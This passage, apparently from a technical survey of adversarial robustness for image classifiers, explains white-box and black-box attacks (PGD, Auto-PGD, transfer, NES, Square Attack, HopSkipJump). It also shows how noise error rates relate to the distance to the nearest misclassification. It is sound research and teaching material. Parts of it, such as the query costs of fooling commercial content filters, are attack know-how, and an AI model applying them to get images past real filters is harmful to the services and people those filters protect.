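Here f_y is the score of the correct class, and f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the loss. A positive value means the classifier mislabels the image.

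The new loss mattered more than the new step rule. Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss left 54.00%. Auto-PGD with the new loss left 48.53%. The difference was much larger for some networks. One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong labels in turn. The experiment with 100,000 restarts could not have exposed such networks, because more restarts don't help if the loss gives no direction anywhere.

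### Accuracy under these attacks

Dong, Fu and colleagues ran several gradient attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). The table compares an ordinary network with the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% |
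| FGSM | 21.6% | 56.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Iterated FGSM (PGD without the random start) | 0.0% | 48.3% |

A tester who used only FGSM would credit the ordinary network with 21.6% accuracy, when the correct figure is zero. The networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The distances are at least as informative as the accuracies. Under iterated FGSM, the median change needed to fool the ordinary network was 0.002, about half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. For the adversarially trained network, it was 0.030, or between 7 and 8 steps.

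Later attacks have lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only slightly, so the 2017 conjecture about PGD was close to right for this network. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Croce and Hein reduced it to 44.75% using Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and to 44.28% with their new loss.

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was 65.87%, compared with 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. Bunzel checked the leaderboard again in July 2026 and found no entry newer than 2024, so the top CIFAR-10 score is still 73.71%, or 75.28% for MeanSparse if only AutoAttack is used. The best ImageNet score, also from a MeanSparse network, is 62.12% at the smaller limit of 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy. An adapted attack lowered the CIFAR-10 version's score by about two points, so the ImageNet score may also be slightly high. CIFAR-100,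 which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, remains much harder, with a best score of 44.78%.

### Why testers assume full access

All of these scores assume an attacker who has the weights, partly because weights may not stay secret. An employee can leak them or an intruder can copy them, and a score that depended on their secrecy would then be worthless. Many weights were never secret. The software library that Croce and colleagues maintain gives anyone access to more than 80 robust networks, and a company that builds its product on a public network gives attackers most of what they need.

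Carlini and Wagner call full access to the network "a conservative and realistic assumption" because an attacker who can only query a network can train a surrogate on its outputs, then transfer perturbations from the surrogate to the original.

The best argument for white-box testing, though, is that a stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on worst-case accuracy, as Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *RobustBlack*. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's output scores, and 44.28% under the best version of Auto-PGD. A tester with only the first figure would overstate the network's robustness by almost nine percentage points. This argument holds even if no attacker would ever have the weights, because the tester uses them to measure robustness.

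Real attackers seldom have the access that a white-box attack requires. Someone trying to get a picture past a commercial filter can usually only upload it and perhaps see the label it receives. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet and found that even simple defences stopped most of them. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary network but 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained one from 2020. If that is the realistic threat, a white-box score seems to understate how robust a classifier is in practice.

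Low success rates for black-box attacks reflect the attacks available at the time, and they can rise even if the target doesn't change. Djilani and colleagues found that BASES, an attack that combines surrogates with queries, fooled the most robust networks 1.26% of the time. When they gave it newer robust networks as surrogates, the rate rose to 12.55%. Worst-case accuracy doesn't depend on which attacks have been invented, so it is worth estimating as closely as possible.

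They also found that networks trained to withstand strong white-box attacks resisted black-box ones better, so a white-box score is a reasonable proxy for black-box robustness when choosing between networks. Most of the evidence comes from adversarially trained networks and may not apply to defences that block the gradient.

The objection holds for anyone who wants to know how often attacks will succeed in practice. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy when the attacker ran PGD on an ordinarily trained copy and transferred the result, but only 45.8% when the attacker had the network's weights. An operator whose weights are secret, and whose likely attackers have nothing better than such a copy, would badly overestimate the danger by planning for 45.8% accuracy.

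## Black-box attacks by transfer, scores and labels

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can't compute its gradient, but another network's gradient may be close enough to use. The attacker can also query the target and see from its outputs which changes bring it closer to a mistake.

### Attacking a surrogate instead

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack such as PGD on a surrogate network and submits the altered picture to the target. The surrogate may be a public network for a similar task. An attacker who has no suitable network can submit pictures to the target and train one on those pictures and the labels the target returns. The surrogate doesn't have to be as accurate as the target, as long as it makes similar mistakes.

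In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used only 800 queries to train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to imitate classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They then altered inputs to fool the imitation. The Amazon classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the altered inputs and the Google one 88.94%. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that the attackers in such experiments controlled the hosted classifiers' training data, which a real attacker rarely would.

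Papernot and colleagues also measured transfer between different kinds of model on MNIST. A decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests and has no gradient, mislabelled 87.42% of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression. The neural network mislabelled at most 38.27% of the digits, whichever model the attack had used. The changes were large, up to 0.25 per pixel for most of the models.

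Liu and colleagues moved the test to ImageNet, using 100 pictures that five well-known networks all classified correctly. They altered each picture to fool one network and showed it to the other four, whose accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. These changes were also large, with a root-mean-square size (the square root of the average squared change) of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, while a limit of 8/255 allows at most 8. Changes with a root-mean-square size below 2 also fooled the network they were made for, but they transferred poorly.

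Making the target give a chosen wrong label is harder. When Liu and colleagues used existing methods with a single surrogate, the target almost never gave the chosen label. Attacking several surrogates at once worked much better, probably because a change that fools several networks depends less on the peculiarities of any one. Pictures made this way also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose network, training data and labels the researchers didn't know.

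### Why networks share mistakes

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, although the decision boundaries lined up well. This contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier explanation of transfer, which was that different models learn similar weights, so the same direction is harmful to all of them.

Attacks can transfer between networks even when their gradients are almost at right angles. A small step exactly at right angles to a network's gradient doesn't change its loss, but in a space with 150,528 dimensions, two gradients can be almost at right angles and still be much more closely aligned than chance. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in that space, it is typically about 0.0026 in size, so two gradients with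 a cosine of 0.05 would be about 19 times as closely aligned as chance. Gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes to a picture, whereas the changes that transferred were large.

The training data may also explain transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons for transfer unknown but cites a 2019 proposal by Andrew Ilyas and others that different networks learn the same patterns from pictures, including some that help predict the label but that people don't notice or rely on. In the 5 × 5 pictures of Fawzi and colleagues, slight extra brightness is such a pattern. Any two classifiers that learn it will make the same mistake when someone darkens a vertical line, even if they have nothing else in common.

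### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the target's scores can measure its gradient directly. For each pixel value, the attacker submits one copy of the picture with that value raised by a small amount h and another with it lowered by h. Then

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. This central difference takes two queries per value, so one gradient on CIFAR-10 costs 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, and 100 steps of PGD cost 614,400. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, a single gradient costs 301,056.

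Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut this cost by measuring the slope in random directions instead of one pixel value at a time. Their estimator comes from a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The attacker draws n images of Gaussian noise, u₁ to uₙ, adds and subtracts a small multiple σ of each, and computes

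∇P(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

where P is the probability of the label that the attacker wants. The bracket measures how much P rises along uᵢ, so directions that help get a large positive weight and directions that hurt get a negative one. In the average, the parts of the noise that have nothing to do with the gradient mostly cancel.

The estimate is rough but needs few queries. If P is close to linear around a CIFAR-10 image, 50 pairs of queries give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.13. A step of fixed ℓ2 length in that direction changes P by about 13% as much as a step along the exact gradient, using 1.6% of the queries needed to get the exact gradient.

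Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate in PGD to attack an ImageNet network with 78% clean accuracy. For each image, the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or almost 13/255. They also adapted the attack to classifiers that return less information. The costs in the last column below are based on the price they quote for a commercial content filter at the time, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

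| Each query returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of every class | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

If the model returns only the top score, the attacker can't see the probability of the target label until that label ranks first. The adapted attack therefore starts from an image already in the target class and gradually blends in the original image, using gradient steps to keep the target label on top. Ilyas and colleagues used a version of this attack against Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for at most ten labels.

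### Square Attack: random proposals with feedback

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack changes random squares of the picture and uses the target's scores to decide which changes to keep. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from a copy of the picture with changes of +ε and −ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
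3. Submit the picture and compute the margin, f_y − maxₖ≠y fₖ, which is the correct class's lead over its closest rival.
4. Keep the new square if the margin has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the margin is negative, which means that the label is wrong.

*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the squares are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, whose filters respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels.

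Step 4 makes the attack stronger than a noise test, even though every proposal is random. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) omits this step when it writes the update as xᵏ⁺¹ = xᵏ + Δ, where Δ is the change to the random square. Taken literally, that formula would only keep adding random changes.

The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 shows how much this feedback helps. Its cat picture has a score of 0.5, and a set of random signs at 8/255 typically shifts the score by about 0.017. Changing the label takes a shift almost 29 times as large, so even a billion independent draws would almost certainly fail. With access to the score, an attacker can start from one such draw and reverse the sign of the change at one randomly chosen value at a time, keeping the reversal only if the score falls. About half of the reversals help, each lowering the score by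 0.00063, so the label flips after about 1,600 queries, with the change to each value still at 8/255.

On ImageNet networks, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack when any wrong label counted as success. Gradient masking doesn't affect the attack, and it outperformed gradient-based white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues used the attack to make a network label cats as dogs. It succeeded on 137 of 150 pictures within 10,000 steps, though with a generous ℓ∞ limit of 0.1.

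### Searching with labels alone

If the target returns only a label, that label is informative only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the image can switch it. Label-only attacks therefore go to the boundary first and then move along it towards the original image.

The Boundary Attack does this by trial and error. Each step changes the picture slightly at random, keeping it about as far from the original, and then moves it slightly closer to the original. The attacker discards the step if the label becomes correct, and adjusts the step sizes during the attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* reported that the final changes were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks. But every discarded step uses a query and rules out only one direction.

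Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the labels to estimate a direction instead. Each round has three parts:

1. A binary search between the original and a mislabelled picture finds the boundary. Ten queries narrow its position down by a factor of 1,024.
2. The attacker adds B small random changes u₁ to u_B to the boundary picture, one at a time, and records φ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The average of φᵦuᵦ points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
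3. The attacker jumps in that direction and starts the next round from the new picture.

On a flat boundary, 100 labels give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.14 on CIFAR-10, no worse than NES gets from 100 scores. Attacks that use labels need extra queries to find the boundary again after every jump and to handle boundaries that aren't flat. According to *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump had a higher success rate and a smaller median change to the image than the Boundary Attack, and did better against several MNIST defences with the same number of queries.

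*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly. The attacker tries both at the same distance from the original image. If only one produces a wrong label, that direction is better.

The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which took a median of 2.7 million queries, adds random noise to the current picture many times and counts how often the classifier still returns the wanted label. That share rises gradually as the picture moves deeper into the wanted class, so the attacker can use it in place of a score. The attack uses random noise to measure how close the picture is to the boundary, and a separate search uses the measurement.

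### Thirteen attacks on ordinary and robust networks

Most of these success rates come from networks without any defence. Djilani and colleagues tried 13 of the attacks on robust networks as well. Nine of these use only transfer, while Square Attack and SignFlip, a label-only method, use only queries. BASES and TREMBA build perturbations from surrogates and use queries to steer them. Djilani and colleagues first attacked two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They then attacked nine robust networks from RobustBench, the strongest of which was Swin-L, a large transformer.

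The table gives each attack's success rate, which is the share of pictures whose predicted label the attack changed. GHOST represents the transfer attacks, and the table includes the white-box AutoAttack for comparison.

| Attack | What it uses | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | One surrogate | 64.53% | 1.69% | 0.49% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates and queries | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
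| TREMBA | Four surrogates and queries | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| SignFlip | Up to 1,000 labels | at most 40% | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| Square Attack | Up to 1,000 sets of scores | over 40% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | Weights | – | 43.84% | 25.98% |

(The paper also gives 79% for Square Attack on an undefended network, but another passage ties that figure to a limit of 16/255.)

Djilani and colleagues' conclusion that black-box attacks fail against adversarial training is fair for the transfer attacks but too strong for Square Attack, which changed the label of about one picture in six. With at most 1,000 queries per picture, its success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was over a third of AutoAttack's. At 16/255, doubling the query budget raised TREMBA's success rate on this network from 32.67% to 37.79%, although Djilani and colleagues describe the effect of extra queries as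 negligible.

The transfer attacks did badly largely because their surrogates were ordinary networks. When Djilani and colleagues ran GHOST with an adversarially trained surrogate, its success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L but fell from 49.36% to 17.95% against the ordinary ResNet-50. They also compared the networks' gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust networks were more similar to one another than to those of ordinary networks, even across very different architectures.

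LGV, another transfer attack, gained almost nothing from the same robust surrogate. LGV retrains the surrogate before attacking, and Djilani and colleagues found that this reduced the surrogate's robust accuracy to zero, while the GHOST versions kept about 51.5%. This supports the view that the surrogate's robustness caused the difference between the two attacks.

Defences can also rank differently under transfer attacks than under white-box attacks, depending on how well the surrogate matches the target. One defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, does about as well as Swin-L under AutoAttack. But BASES with ordinary surrogates changed 4.77% of its labels, compared with 1.26% of Swin-L's. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network makes the defence vulnerable to this attack.

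### Surrogates that know too much

A typical transfer experiment uses a surrogate trained on the same ImageNet pictures and 1,000 classes as the target. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that a real attacker would know neither. To see how much this matters, they collected about 2 million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on a small part of them, with 2 to about 25 classes. They then trained other networks to generate perturbations that fool these surrogates, and tested the perturbations on ordinary ImageNet networks.

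With one surrogate that recognised only a single class, the targets' accuracy dropped by 20.51%. With three or four surrogates of about 25 classes each, it dropped by 54% to 58%. With ImageNet networks of the same architectures as surrogates, it dropped by 58% to 72%, 4 to 14 percentage points more for the same combination of architectures.

Shared data therefore makes transfer look stronger than it is, but transfer still occurs without it. Shared data may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers' own surrogates were trained on only about 1,000 pictures per class and were probably worse classifiers. The test also covered just six classes and one way of generating perturbations.

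### How realistic black-box attacks are

Papers often justify black-box attacks as realistic because real attackers seldom have the target model's weights. Panebianco and colleagues add that public image-recognition services often return scores for the top few classes, so an attacker may get more than a label. But many published attacks need more than this access. They may also require thousands of queries, large changes to the image, or an image that reaches the classifier unaltered.

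A score-based attack on a single picture was cheap at 2018 prices, but the provider may detect it by noticing thousands of almost identical pictures from one account or a sudden rise in traffic. ECLIPSE, an attack that Panebianco and colleagues designed to be practical, still needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture. A pure transfer attack avoids this problem, but its success rates against robust networks are the lowest in the table.

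Panebianco and colleagues also saved the altered pictures as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads. They counted a picture as surviving if the network's confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05. Only 15.33% of the pictures from Square Attack survived, along with 18.67% of those from ECLIPSE and 2% or fewer of those from the two other attacks. In their conclusion, they report that ECLIPSE succeeded in 89% of cases, but that is the share of pictures for which confidence fell by less than 0.3. Since ECLIPSE stops as soon as confidence in the wrong label passes 0.5, a drop of 0.2 could be enough to undo the attack.

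A simple detector also separated Square Attack pictures from unaltered ones almost perfectly. In a survey of 127 people, more than half of the answers rated the changes "very much visible" at a limit of 0.05, though visibility matters less if no person looks at the upload.

The compression result probably understates what a determined attacker can do. The attacks optimised their images against a network that received them uncompressed, and the images were compressed only afterwards. If the service compresses every upload before classifying it, the attacker's queries pass through the same compression, and the answers show which changes survive it. Djilani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini in which preprocessing made attacks that ignored it about seven times less effective, but attacks that accounted for it overcame it easily.

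## Random noise and the distance to the nearest error

For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights, moving every pixel value by 8/255 lowers the cat picture's score by 0.96 if an attacker picks the signs, but random signs typically shift it by only about 0.017. The attacker's small changes all lower the score, while random ones mostly cancel out. Researchers can use the same arithmetic to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error from its mistakes on noisy pictures.

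### Why random changes cancel

Call the size of each weight w and the size of each change ε. Changing one pixel value then shifts the score by εw, either up or down. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights makes all d shifts go down, for a total of εwd. With random signs, about half the shifts go up and half go down. The shifts are independent and each has a variance of (εw)², so their sum has a variance of d(εw)² and a standard deviation of εw√d. The attacker's total is larger by a factor of

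εwd / (εw√d) = √d

which is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

For random noise to change the predicted label of the cat picture, the classifier's score would have to fall by about 29 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance of that is below one in 10¹⁷⁹.

The same factor applies to distances. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it and has an ℓ2 length of 0.90. A random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, with typically only 1/√d of its length perpendicular to it, so a random change has to be about √d times as long to cross, 0.90 × 55 ≈ 50. Spread over all the pixel values, that changes each by 0.90, enough to turn black almost white.

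Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that the √d factor holds for every linear classifier. They defined robustness to noise as the largest ℓ2 size at which random changes flip the label no more than a given share of the time. For a share of 1%, this is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the smallest harmful change. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every picture scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1. The smallest harmful change averaged 0.08, while robustness to noise was 0.97, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class (0.72).

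### Searching among a few random directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attacks that lie between random noise and a full search. The attacker draws m random directions and can make any change within the m-dimensional subspace they span. With m = 1 this is random noise of adjustable strength, and with m = d, the number of input dimensions, it is the worst case. The smallest change within the subspace that causes an error is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one overall.

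If the boundary is flat, an arrow of length 1 pointing straight across it has a component of length about √(m/d) inside a random m-dimensional subspace. An attacker who moves along that component approaches the boundary at only about √(m/d) of the full rate, which is why the attacker has to go about √(d/m) times as far.

In a picture with d input values, a search among m random directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one that causes an error. If m is 1% of d, this factor is 10, however many pixels the picture has. On an ImageNet picture, a single random direction needs a change about 388 times as large as the smallest, while a search among 1,505 random directions needs one 10 times as large. The gradient estimate of Ilyas and colleagues works for the same reason. Its 50 random directions on CIFAR-10 gave a cosine with the true gradient of about √(50/3,072), or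 0.13.

For a single direction, √d is only a typical value. Half of all random directions run even closer to parallel with the decision boundary and need more than 1.5√d times the smallest change, while one in twenty needs less than 0.51√d times.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and curvature can break the rule because a random change travels a long way almost parallel to the boundary before crossing it. Suppose the boundary is at distance r and curves like a sphere of radius ρ. At a sideways distance t, it deviates from its tangent plane by about t²/(2ρ). In a random subspace, t is about r√(d/m), so the deviation is about r²d/(2ρm). The rule can hold only if this deviation is small compared with r.

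Fawzi and colleagues' condition has this form. They define ρ as the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side at its most curved point. For large m, they require ρ to be at least 5d/m times r, which keeps the deviation below about a tenth of r. With m = 0.01d, ρ must be at least 500 times r, the distance to the boundary. When the condition holds, the smallest harmful change in the subspace is, with high probability, between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · r. The condition applies separately to the boundary with each nearby class, so sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

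Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so they tested the rule's predictions instead, on 1,000 pictures for each of four networks. At m = d/4 the rule predicts a factor of 2, and the measured averages were within 1% of that. At m = d/100 it predicts 10, and the averages were between 10.4 and 11.0. They didn't report averages for m = 1, so for networks the full √d factor is largely an extrapolation. One illustration is consistent with that factor: purely random noise on a picture of a cauliflower had to be clearly visible before the label changed.

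Another experiment used partly random directions, each an image of the word "NIPS", "SPAIN" or "2016" in some position and size. There was one direction for every 228 pixel values. The researchers combined these words at different strengths into a change too faint to see, which made a network label a picture "pineapple". An attacker can therefore succeed even when the pattern is severely restricted, as long as there are still some patterns to search through.

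These networks date from 2016 or earlier and were trained in the ordinary way. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) directly measured the curvature of the decision boundary in CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary curved much less within random subspaces than within subspaces of harmful directions, and adversarial training made it flatter. The lower curvature in random subspaces supports the √d argument, which needs the boundary to be flat mainly along random directions.

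They also found many harmful directions around each picture. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and in the ordinary network the changes became noticeable only beyond the 50th. A flat boundary can supply only one such direction, because a movement at right angles to the shortest path never reaches it, so nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, could supply at most nine. But even 50 directions are few among 3,072, and typically only 13% of a random change's length lies within the subspace they span.

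### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy is an ℓ2 distance of about σ√d = 5.54 from the original. Ford and colleagues calculated how far the nearest error would be from the original if the network mislabeled a share μ of these copies.

They modelled the error set as a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension. If the boundary is at distance r, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. Solving for r gives

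r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. The noisy copies are about 24 times as far away. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and most noisy points would be closer to the image than the nearest error is.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Noisy copies lie further away by a factor of |
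|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Very large reductions in the error rate under random noise barely increase the distance to the nearest error. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) argues that harmful changes must be a very small subset of all possible changes, because otherwise a few noisy samples would include one. That is right, but rare errors can still be close to the original image.

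If all pixel values influence the score equally, a distance of 0.23 is a change of about one step per value on the 0-to-255 scale. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves each value by about 25 steps, yet it causes an error in only one of a hundred draws.

The formula also explains the result for the handwritten 4s and 5s. At an error rate of 1%, it implies that tolerable random changes are √784/2.33 ≈ 12.0 times as large as the smallest harmful one. Fawzi and colleagues measured averages of 0.97 and 0.08, a ratio of about 12.1.

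### What a thousand correct answers leave open

A tester can only estimate μ from a limited number of draws. Suppose a network correctly labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture. If the true error rate were 0.3%, this would still happen with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 0.3%. By the half-space formula with σ = 0.1, the nearest error could then be as close as 0.27.

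Testing more noisy copies increases the distance only slowly. With a million error-free copies, the upper limit on the error rate falls to three in a million and the distance rises to 0.45. To support robustness at an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the size RobustBench uses, the error rate would have to be below about three in ten million, which takes around ten million error-free copies of each picture to confirm.

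Nonzero error rates this low are common. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures with σ = 0.1 and tested it at the same noise level. For about 40% of the test pictures, the network mislabelled at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. If the error rate for a picture is exactly 0.1%, a test of 1,000 random noisy copies has a 37% chance of finding no errors.

Stronger noise reduces the number of draws needed to find errors. At σ = 0.25, a flat boundary at distance 0.5 causes errors in 2.3% of noisy copies, so a few hundred draws are enough to detect them. But those copies lie at a distance of almost 14 from the original, so the estimate is reliable only if the boundary stays nearly flat over a much longer distance.

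In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) report an extreme case of the sampling problem. They created a 500-dimensional dataset with two classes, points on a sphere of radius 1 and points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. Their network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere, so that the correct label could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

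### How well networks fit the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that produces a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. PGD gives only an upper bound, so some true distances may be shorter. The search also covered distances only up to 1.

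On one CIFAR-10 picture, an ordinary network mislabelled about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. On an ImageNet picture of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a distance of 0.25 for that label, and an attack targeting it succeeded at 0.19. But an attack that could choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The error rate for one wrong label can therefore be a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

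Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noisy copies that the network had mislabelled. Each copy was about 2.8 away from the original CIFAR-10 picture, but their average was only 0.33 away and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancelled most of the noise but kept the shift towards the boundary that the copies shared. HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, uses the same effect to estimate which direction to move in.

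### What isoperimetry proves

The good fit was observed in particular networks, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a theorem that holds for error sets of any shape. It implies that if a network mislabels a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as in the half-space formula.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality takes its name from the old problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, which a circle solves. In the Gaussian version, the problem is to shape an error set that contains 1% of the noisy copies so that as few others as possible lie near it. The best shape is a half-space. At σ = 0.1, this means that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error set, even though the network labels 99% of them correctly.

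Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and found that five networks were close to this limit. These networks can become much more robust to attacks that start from noisy pictures only if they misclassify fewer noisy pictures.

The theorem doesn't cover the unaltered picture. For example, a classifier could label everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 picture correctly and everything farther away wrongly. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy copies would fall outside that distance. A typical noisy copy, 5.54 from the picture, would be less than 0.2 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the picture itself would be 5.71 from the nearest one. The picture can also be closer to an error than the formula predicts, since a tiny region of errors right next to it would hardly affect the error rate in noise. For unaltered pictures, the formula therefore describes an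 observed pattern, and the actual distance is not guaranteed to be at least or at most what it predicts.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem about unaltered inputs for their two spheres. For any classifier that mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in d dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d. At μ = 1% and d = 500, that is 0.10. A classifier can avoid this bound only by making no errors at all, as one of their simpler networks did with unlimited training data. With a million training points, the same kind of network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but its decision boundary was wrong in most of the 500 dimensions.

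Dohmatob (2020) points out in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that results of this type need two assumptions. The first is that the classifier makes some errors on ordinary data, which is nearly always true. The second is that the data of each class is concentrated, meaning that almost every example lies close to any set that holds a fair share of them. Points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property, but it is much harder to prove for photographs because a proof needs an exact description of how the pictures are distributed. Dohmatob's own bounds apply even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary data, but they also depend on the distribution of the classes.

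### When noise predicts robustness

It seems wrong to call noise a weak test if the error rate in noise predicts the distance to the nearest error, as it does surprisingly well on many networks. Testing with noise also takes little compute and needs no gradient. Ford and colleagues recommend that papers on defences report accuracy under noise and other corruptions, partly as a check on suspect defences.

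To predict the distance, the tester has to add noise strong enough to cause errors, count the errors, and convert the count with the formula. Testers usually instead add noise of the same size as an attack's perturbation and take the resulting accuracy as a measure of robustness, but they learn very little this way. For a flat boundary at a distance of 0.23 on CIFAR-10, noise with a typical ℓ2 size of 0.23 has a standard deviation of only 0.0042 per value. The boundary is then 55 standard deviations away, so the measured accuracy would be perfect.

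The prediction also fails for some networks. The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, but a noise test would have ranked it below an ordinary network. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy for the adversarially trained network and 96.9% for the ordinary one. When they turned random pixels black, accuracy was 27.5% and 81.4%, respectively.

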